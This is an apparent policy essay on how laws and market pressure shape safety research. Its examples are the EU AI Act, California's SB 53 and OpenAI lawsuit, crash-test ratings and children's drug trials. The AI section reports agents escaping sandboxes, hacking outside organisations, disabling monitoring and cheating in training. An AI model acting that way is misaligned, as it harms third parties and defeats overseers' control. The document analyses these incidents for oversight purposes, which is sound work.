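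The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the work on the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

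The number of capable officials may matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose a thorough study of manipulation costs €2 million and a superficial one costs €100,000. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If the superficial study adds even a 1% chance of that fine, its expected cost rises by €6 million, and the thorough study is the better choice. If officials can't tell the two studies apart, the superficial one adds no risk and saves the company €1.9 million, however high the maximum fine is.

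### Risks the company can leave out

Each company decides which risks to assess beyond the four named ones. It must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. The company must consider these examples too, but it can conclude that they are not systemic.

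That conclusion may be easy to defend, because a systemic risk has to come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model than Grok can undress people in photographs, and people can become emotionally dependent on a simple chatbot. A company could therefore argue that neither harm is a systemic risk, however many people it affects. The AI Office might disagree, since a more capable chatbot may also be harder to give up. X's decision to leave Grok out of its reports under the Digital Services Act shows the risk of giving companies such discretion.

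The Code lists collusion and conflict between AI models as possible sources of risk but not as a named risk, so a company has to take them into account but may not have to test for them separately. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect risks from interactions between AI systems, among other subjects.

There are good reasons to keep the list of named risks short. A company that had to fully assess every possible harm might do all the assessments badly, and a longer list would still omit dangers that nobody has foreseen. Under the Code, a company that learns its model led to someone's death must also report this to the AI Office within ten days, or within 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental health. It must then consider such incidents when it next decides which risks to assess, so a neglected risk can be added to its list after people have been hurt.

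## Models tested and used only inside the company

Incident reports work best for products the public uses, but AI companies also run models that nobody outside the company can access. Their staff may use a new model for months before customers can, or use one that never goes on sale. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the research group Apollo Research.

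Employees use these models for tasks like writing code, reviewing security and, increasingly, developing the next model. The last use causes the most concern because if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

### Why outside pressure is weak here

A bank can't ask how often a model breaks its rules if it doesn't know the model exists. It may benefit from internal safety research later, when the company sells a version of the model, but until then it can't pressure the company by refusing to buy.

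The developer still has a selfish reason to study how its own agents misbehave, much as it does for studying prompt injection. But it has no selfish reason to consider outsiders' losses, and it may accept considerable risk to itself if the model helps it stay ahead of a competitor.

A company gets bad publicity only if outsiders learn of a problem. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Groups that grade companies have paid little attention to how companies use models internally. The Future of Life Institute's survey for its July 2026 index had three questions on internal use, compared with 16 on whistleblowing policies.

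A victim can sue over harm from an internal model, but only after working out whose model it was. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know that the intruder came from another company's experiment.

Product law usually begins to apply when somebody sells or supplies a product. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act follows this approach and assumes that regulators can draw a clear boundary around a system at the moment of deployment. But an AI agent with access to a computer network can harm strangers during a test, whereas a product such as a toaster can't harm them while it is still in the factory.

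### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to a "sandbox", a test environment without ordinary internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint that Xinhua describes.

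The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

Several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. But OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had played the largest confirmed part (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

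Other companies had similar incidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In July KQED pointed out that the remaining developers' silence didn't prove that their models had had no such incidents. Two months later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

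### When the AI Act begins to apply

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. It also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

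The argument for treating the summer incidents as exempt is that the companies were testing, and at least one of the models had never been on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to models still in testing.

Pistillo sets out the opposing case, at least for models that a company's staff already use. Under the Act's introductory text, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes the developer's own use of it in the EU. A model can do little on its own, so a company that wants it to write and run code has to connect it to other software, which creates an AI system. On this reading, the model is legally on the market even though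 nobody can buy it.

The same introductory text also states that the duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could more easily claim this exemption for an agent that sorts its invoices than for one that writes the training code for its next product.

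The exemption for scientific research is also a problem because the Act doesn't define the term. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year from work to develop or scale up a product. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would be scientific research, while using an agent to make commercial training more efficient would be product research. The comparison is imperfect because, as Pistillo acknowledges, some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, and a scientific discovery about AI may end up in a product.

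The European Commission goes further than Pistillo. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If a company starts to train a model in January, tests it in February, lets its programmers in Paris use it from March and sells it in June, its duties begin on a different date under each of the three readings.

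| Reading | Duties begin | If the company never sells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sale or release counts | June | They never begin |
| Pistillo | March | March |
| European Commission | January | Its statement doesn't address this |

It is hard to tell whether the Act applies to the summer incidents because they happened during testing, the February stage of the example. Even Pistillo thinks testing before the first internal use is probably exempt. The answer may depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the internal-only model for other work. It may also differ between models involved in the same break-in, since the case for applying the Act is much stronger for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol than for the internal-only model.

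If the duties apply only to models that are sold, a company can avoid them by keeping its most dangerous model to itself. Pistillo makes the related objection that the Act could then apply to a company's internal use of a weak, specialised system but not to its internal use of a far more capable general-purpose model. There is also a reasonable argument for a broad exemption. OpenAI's hacking test was itself safety research, and a company that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong may run fewer tests. But the exemption could cover the decision to run a dangerous test without excusing a company that runs it in a badly isolated environment.

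### The Commission's first steps

In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the AI Act required about the escape.

By mid-October, the AI Office had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about how they contain and test their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office thought them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal investigations to open in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Publicly, the Commission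 said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Apart from fines, the Commission's main powers work better for products than for experiments. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the EU market would achieve little if the model was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the offending model and switched to another. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead restrict models' access to the internet until the company solves the safety problem.

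### What California's law requires

California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), explicitly mentions internal use. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". It must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

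These summaries are confidential, so the public can't check which companies have filed them or what tests they describe. Late amendments removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies must publish a safety report when they make a new model available to others, but not for a model that stays inside the company.

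SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and the state's reporting form must include a place to say whether the incident involved internal use. The July break-in probably didn't qualify, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

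A model's deception of its own developer can also count as a critical incident, unless it happens in a test designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is slightly narrower than that, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack others. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the state would have to show that the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

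From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual report on the critical incidents it has reviewed. The report would presumably leave out most escapes during testing, although they may be the best early warning of something worse.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that New York's legislature passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days allowed by California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027, so it did not yet require companies to file anything when the break-ins happened.

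### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit relies on general state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

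The nuisance claim could partly solve the problem of third-party harm. An ordinary lawsuit by Hugging Face might recover the cost of one break-in, which seems to have been modest, but the state can sue over the danger to everyone else. The California Attorney General's Office argued that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

The financial threat is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the business-practices law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it found that the company had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.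 The changes it wants the court to order may matter more than the money, because a judge could require better monitoring of models that never go on sale.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. A spokesperson told Boone that the company has also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

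The monitoring now extends to training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so the model may learn to cheat if cheating works. In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Outside reviewers had found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used in July.

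More monitoring doesn't guarantee that the company will notice a problem. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. It's unlikely that any airline or bank requested this research, which deals directly with loss of control.

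Some of the research was done before the break-ins. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job had focused partly on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the computer systems they work on. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all listed the ability to automate AI research as a dangerous capability in their safety frameworks. Apollo Research published a report on the risks of internal use the same year. In April 2026, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system, and it succeeded. The companies therefore knew about the danger but still hadn't contained their models well enough.

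### Law, publicity or alarm

When OpenAI's agents escaped, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months and required OpenAI to have a process for managing the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law may have led to useful work that remains confidential, but it didn't produce enough monitoring to prevent the break-in or alert OpenAI before Hugging Face noticed. One reason may be that the duty covers only catastrophic risks, and a company could sincerely conclude that a hacking test in a sandbox didn't pose one.

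The lawsuit came too late to explain most of the changes. OpenAI acknowledged in July that it needed better protections during tests and better monitoring of them, about four months before California sued. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers in August, and California announced its investigation in September. The threat of legal action may have influenced how far OpenAI went, because it announced the broader monitoring in October, after California's subpoena of September 30 and around the time of the European requests.

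It's harder to separate the effect of publicity from that of the company's own alarm. Hugging Face had published an account of the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have expected the story to disappear. The May incident also involved models that left a test environment and reached an outside service, but it attracted much less attention, and whatever OpenAI did afterwards didn't prevent the July break-in. This suggests that internal alarm wasn't enough without a public failure. But the July incident was also much more serious, and would have alarmed the company more even if nobody else had known about it.

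Other events also suggest real alarm. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that it paused another unreleased model after it escaped from a sandbox. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. Such statements are easy to make, but a company that cared only about its reputation would have had less reason to tell the public that its whole industry was moving too fast.

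Like the lawsuits over chatbots, California's case may discourage companies from studying or publishing their own failures. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its November research on supervision. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish either one. If the disabled monitoring amounted to a critical incident, OpenAI would have had to report it, but only to the state. A duty to report every escape to a regulator would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

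## Crash tests for car buyers and crash standards set by law

Laws and lawsuits about AI are too recent to show how pressure from customers and pressure from the law each affect an industry's research in the long run. Carmakers, however, have faced legal safety standards since the 1960s and public crash ratings since 1979, and American officials record every fatal crash on a public road. Researchers can so check which dangers engineers worked on, and sometimes whether fewer people died as a result.

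A car must meet legal standards before anyone may sell it. A poor rating doesn't stop a car from being sold, but it tells buyers how the car performed in tests. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, sets standards and also publishes ratings. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) describes the ratings as consumer information that gives carmakers a reason to go beyond the legal minimum. Two other bodies publish ratings but can't ban a car: the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and Euro NCAP, whose backers include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups.

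Carmakers once doubted that buyers would pay for safety. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its rivals (Arbel, 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). But Volvo made three-point belts standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. Ford may have struggled partly because buyers in 1956 had no easy way to compare how safe cars were.

### The small-overlap test

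In the frontal test that IIHS introduced in 1995, 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* reports that fewer than 20% of the first cars tested earned the top rating, "good", but virtually all did by 2012. The test no longer helped buyers choose, and people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS studied real crashes of cars rated good and found that in nearly a quarter of the serious frontal ones, only a front corner had hit another vehicle, a tree or a pole. Such a crash can miss the main beams that normally absorb the impact.

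In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, two earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, as Claims Journal (2012) reported. Adrian Lund, then IIHS's president, said most carmakers designed their vehicles to do well in the existing tests. Volvo, an exception, had run similar small overlap tests since the late 1980s, and its S60 had the strongest structure of the 11, according to Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*.

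The other companies then caught up. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. The rating explains these changes much better than any of the pressures on AI companies explains their research, because no other organisation ran the test and the manufacturers strengthened the part of the car hit in the test.

The redesigns probably saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares drivers in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and driver age and sex. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal, though the 5% could be due to chance.

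Crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so these figures cover all frontal crashes. If a quarter of the deaths were in small-overlap crashes, and the new designs helped only in those, a 12% reduction overall would mean they prevented about half of the small-overlap deaths. That is a rough upper estimate, because stronger cars may also help in other crashes, and manufacturers may have made other improvements at the same time. The results give little sign that improving a car's rating from acceptable to good saved many more drivers, even though a good rating is more useful in advertising.

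### Strong on one side

IIHS ran the small-overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but the passenger seat is often empty. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings.

| Model | Passenger-side result |
|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Acceptable |
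| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

The engineers also ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. In countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the 40% test on that side, so a company that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both sides against it. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and only on the left. The RAV4 was strong on both sides in the 40% crash but only on the left in the small-overlap crash, a difference that is hard to explain without considering which sides each test covered.

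The manufacturers weren't necessarily cynical, since IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and many buyers must have cared about the person in that seat. They had no way to spot the weakness. Even with the bumper covers off, the Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides.

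IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). The 2017 Ford Escape, which Ford had reinforced only on the driver's side, got a poor rating, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

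Arbel wants a public leaderboard for AI safety and argues that a company can't consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top it. That may be true, but a real achievement can still be narrow. Toyota's RAV4 was strong on the driver's side and weak on the front passenger's side. An AI company could similarly make a model very resistant to the attacks in a public benchmark and leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones.

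### When pedestrians entered the tests

Car buyers have some reason to protect pedestrians, since nobody wants to kill a child and a crash can raise the driver's insurance premium, but they have more reason to pay for their own protection.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First pedestrian results in the main public ratings | 1997 (Euro NCAP) | September 2026 (NHTSA) |
| Legal standard for how car fronts treat pedestrians | October 2005 for new models, at first only up to 2.5 tonnes | Proposed in September 2024 |

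Euro NCAP at first gave pedestrian protection a separate star rating, which buyers could ignore. In 2009 it made the pedestrian tests part of the overall rating, so a car that did badly in them could no longer get five stars. Since then, buyers who want a five-star car for their own safety have also paid for pedestrian protection.

In the United States, Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to add pedestrian protection to its ratings. NHTSA planned to start with 2026 models. The carmakers' trade group supported the change but asked for at least a year's delay because NHTSA hadn't yet published the test procedures, and NHTSA agreed to wait a year. In the first results, 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

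The legal standard has moved even more slowly. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) was still a proposal in February 2026. A separate 2024 rule requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians by September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 2031, because current systems have trouble at high speeds and in poor light (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

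The American pedestrian rating is a separate pass or fail that buyers can disregard, as they could under Euro NCAP's original approach. The trade group objected that a simple pass gives carmakers little reason to make gradual improvements. NHTSA replied that its check marks had worked before. When it began giving them for forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023, 92% did. NHTSA "sees no reason to assume a different outcome" for pedestrian protection.

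Forward collision warning helps drivers avoid crashes that could hurt them, so buyers benefit directly from it. The check marks don't fully explain its spread, since 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to make automatic braking standard. The number of models that pass the pedestrian tests in a few years will be a better guide to the check marks' effect.

### How much the design of the car explains

Pedestrian deaths have fallen in Europe and risen in the United States. The table uses figures from *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, by Naumann, West and colleagues, which compared 28 rich countries, 18 of them in the EU.

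| | Deaths in 2013 | Deaths in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,911 | 7,768 | +58% |
| 18 EU countries together | 4,197 | 2,942 | −30% |
| Poland | 1,140 | 460 | −60% |
| France | 465 | 488 | +5% |
| Canada | 309 | 295 | −5% |

The figures for single countries don't support the idea that European car standards explain this difference. Poland alone accounts for more than half of the fall in the 18 countries. Deaths rose slightly in France, which has the same car standards as Poland. Canadians buy many of the same pickups and SUVs as Americans, yet Canada had no such increase.

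Roads and speed probably matter a great deal. Naumann and colleagues point to wide American roads with fast traffic and shops along them, and to growing poverty in suburbs with few safe places to walk. The pedestrian tests simulate a person hit at 25 mph, and a softer hood is unlikely to save many people hit at twice that speed.

Vehicle size explains some US pedestrian deaths, but estimates vary. A New York Times investigation found that 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians would die each year if vehicles had stayed about the same size over the past 25 years. That is about 10% of the recent increase, according to a summary of The New York Times' *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*. A University of Hawaii study of a different scenario gave a higher estimate, that capping hoods at the height of a modest crossover could prevent nearly 18% of all US pedestrian deaths (Streetsblog USA's *Study*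 (2024)).

Findings are more consistent on what happens once a vehicle hits someone. ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026) gives the newspaper's estimate that each extra inch of hood height raises the odds of death by 2.8%. A typical pickup's hood is about 15 inches higher than a sedan's, which would raise the odds by about 50% (1.028^15 ≈ 1.51). Associated Press' *Vehicles with higher, vertical front ends raise risks for pedestrians* (2023) reported a similar IIHS finding that vehicles with hoods above 40 inches were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with low, sloping hoods.

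European law hasn't stopped car hoods from getting taller. ETSC, a road safety group in Brussels, cites research that found they rise by about half a centimetre a year. A car can pass a test of how hard its surfaces hit a pedestrian even if its hood is taller than the previous model's.

A legal standard can even increase the danger to people outside the car. A 2009 American rule required roofs to withstand three times the vehicle's weight. Like the crash-test ratings, it mainly protected people inside the car, in this case during rollovers. Many manufacturers complied by thickening the pillars beside the windshield, which widened drivers' blind spots, according to Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* (2026). No one knows how many pedestrians died as a result.

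GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) projects 6,732 American pedestrian deaths for 2025, the third annual decrease in a row. The new pedestrian ratings can't have caused the decline, because NHTSA hadn't published any yet.

### Applying this to AI companies

IIHS found the small-overlap problem in records of real crashes and later used such records to check whether its test predicted deaths. An AI rating body could do something similar for hijacked agents or wrong answers about refunds, which happen often enough to be counted, but not for an engineered pandemic. A rating for that risk would depend on a test that nobody had checked against actual harm, and Google DeepMind's manipulation study shows that a plausible measure can be badly misleading.

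The European approach to pedestrians may be easier to copy. If a single rating covered safeguards against both prompt injection and help with building weapons, a supplier would have to work on both to win customers who cared only about prompt injection. This would work only if buyers cared about the rating and the tests changed often. IIHS took four years to check the passenger side, and an AI company would replace its models several times in that period.

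Independence would be harder to achieve. IIHS crashes the cars itself, so a manufacturer can't choose the test or decide whether it has passed. The public grades for AI companies rely mostly on what the companies disclose. Carmakers also submit their own results for NHTSA's pedestrian rating, but a tester who doubts those results can buy the car and crash it. Outsiders would need a company's permission, or a law giving them access, to test an AI model that the company uses only internally.

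## Drug trials in children: a reward and a requirement compared

To learn how a medicine affects children, researchers have to give it to some of them. For decades American drug companies mostly avoided running such trials. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug to children once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for adults, but without such trials they often had to guess the dose. Scaling an adult dose down by weight isn't reliable, because a child's body may absorb and break down the drug differently.

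The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012), a review for the FDA, explains why companies were reluctant to test drugs in children. Children are a small market, and trials in them are hard to run because few children have any given disease, ethical rules limit what researchers may do, and parents have little reason to risk a placebo when a doctor can already prescribe the drug. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data on children but didn't require it, and very few new studies followed. The United States then tried both a reward and a legal requirement for studying whether a drug is safe and effective in children.

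### Six months without generic competition

Since 1997, a company that carries out FDA-requested studies in children has earned six more months without competition from cheaper generic copies. The extension covers every product with the same active ingredient, including those for adults. The company earns it even if the drug does not work in children.

Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, estimated what the reward was worth. They assumed that a company gives a 10% discount on listed sales, keeps half of the rest after production and marketing costs, and pays 30% tax. Six extra months on a drug with yearly sales S are then worth

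0.9 · 0.5 · 0.7 · 0.5 · S ≈ 0.16 · S

before an adjustment for the wait until the money arrives. A drug with $1 billion in yearly sales brings in about $158 million, however few children need it.

From 2002 to 2004, companies submitted results on 59 drugs. Li and colleagues picked one drug from each of nine disease areas and used the companies' reports to estimate the cost of its trials.

| Disease studied | Cost of trials after tax ($ million) | Company's net gain ($ million) | Result for children |
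|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 6.9 | 507.9 | Approved for ages 1–17 |
| Depression and anxiety | 34.7 | 242.4 | No benefit shown; warning about suicidal thoughts |
| Brittle bone disease | 7.7 | 207.8 | No improvement in pain or fractures |
| Asthma and allergy | 14.3 | 178.2 | No concerns about growth |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6.2 | 134.3 | Too little data to recommend use |
| Tumours that resist treatment | 3.7 | 119.1 | Safety and benefit still not established |
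| Attention deficit disorder | 30.1 | 69.6 | Higher doses gave no extra benefit |
| High blood pressure | 10.4 | 40.9 | New information on dosing |
| Bacterial infection | 13.2 | −8.9 | Approved, but not recommended for meningitis |

The gains had little to do with how much work a company did or how useful the results were. The reflux trials enrolled about 200 children and earned more than half a billion dollars, while the antibiotic trials enrolled about 600 and lost money.

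Five of these nine drugs had yearly sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of all 59, so the table makes the reward look more generous than it usually was. The median drug among the 59 sold about $181 million a year. Under the formula, its reward would be about $29 million, still nearly three times the median cost of the trials. The researchers concluded that the programme overpaid for the best-selling drugs. Several of them worked for the FDA or had received research money from drug companies, but their results weren't favourable to either.

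The evidence that companies favored drugs with large adult sales is mixed. Few drugs reach $1 billion a year in sales, so 13 of 59 is probably well above their share of the market. But 23 of the 59 sold less than $150 million, and Li and colleagues stress how widely sales varied. The reward failed for drugs that had already lost their protection, because there was nothing left to extend. In 2002 Congress told the National Institutes of Health to arrange studies of those drugs at public expense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* (2025) proposed $25 million a year for that work, about a twentieth of the gain on the reflux drug. Adult patients and their insurers pay for the reward through six more months of high prices.

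### A requirement for new drugs

The FDA first required studies in children through a rule that took effect in April 1999. A court struck the rule down in 2002 because the agency had exceeded its authority, and Congress restored the main parts in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. The act applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient or for a new use, form, dosing schedule or way of taking an existing one. The FDA can waive the studies if, for example, the disease doesn't occur in children. It often defers them until after approval because the drug is ready for adults.

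The Institute of Medicine counted more than 420 changes to drug labels, the official instructions for doctors, from July 1998 to October 2011. The reward alone led to nearly 150, the requirement alone to at least 180, and the two together to 50. The FDA issued more than 90 requests for trials under the reward program in 1999, but later only about a dozen a year. From 2008 to 2010, the requirement alone produced more than 60% of label changes.

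That early surge is good evidence that the reward worked, since encouragement alone had achieved so little. But the FDA's rule also took effect in 1999, so some companies may have claimed the reward for studies they expected to have to do anyway. Biologics, medicines made from living sources, offer a partial check because the requirement has covered them since 1999 but the reward only since 2010. Almost 90% of the biologics that the Institute of Medicine examined had been studied in children to some extent or had a label that covered children. Companies evidently didn't need the reward for most of these, although a separate law grants seven years of exclusivity to drugs for rare diseases, many of which affect children.

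### Diseases, ages and bad news

*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 required studies of 166 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Drugs for the nervous system accounted for 27% of the studies, drugs for infections for 21%, and cancer drugs for only 5%. Under the reward, 9 of the 59 drugs (15%) from 2002 to 2004 were for cancer. The reward seems to have reached childhood cancer more often, though the periods differ and the first percentage is of studies while the second is of drugs.

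About a third of the required studies were mainly about safety, compared with only one of the 27 trials that Li and colleagues examined. However, trials that test whether a drug works also record side effects.

Both policies produced little research on newborns. From 1998 to 2010, only 23 of more than 350 label changes included information from studies in babies under a month old. Hospitals mostly treat newborns with older drugs, which the requirement doesn't cover and which have no protection left for the reward to extend. In the later group of required studies, 18% enrolled newborns, compared with 79% that enrolled adolescents.

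The reward may have been better at producing unwelcome answers. Of the 59 drugs, 12 did not work in the children studied. FDA advisers called for a suicide warning on certain antidepressants based mostly on trials that companies had run for the reward. If a company gets the six months whatever a trial shows, it loses nothing by reporting a bad result except perhaps some adult sales. Under the requirement, a company gains only if the result is good, because it can then market the drug for children. McGonigle and colleagues found that approvals for children took an average of 5.7 years to appear on labels, while warnings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective for children took 8.3 years. Only seven drugs had such warnings, and the public data don't explain the delay, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

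Neither policy often led to children receiving a drug for a disease it didn't already treat. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, summarised a study of 54 drugs that earned the reward from 2007 to 2012. Companies spent $4.9 billion on trials of these drugs with 20,240 children. For 29 drugs the trials extended an adult use to younger patients, and for three they led to a new use.

### Late studies and weak penalties

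Of 222 required studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24% by the original deadline and 55% in all. Ten years after the drugs were approved, about 60% of the studies were complete, when 92% should have been. By then, only about half of the drugs had any results from these studies on their labels.

It is unfair to the requirement to compare this with the reward's better-looking record. By 2011 only about half of the FDA's requests had led to studies that earned the reward. Companies are free to ignore the requests, so nobody counts the rest as late. Companies themselves had proposed about 80% of the requests, presumably for studies they thought they could finish. The reward also allows long delays. In Li and colleagues' calculations, three of the nine drugs had less than a year of protection left when companies submitted the results, so doctors had been prescribing them to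 children for years without the information.

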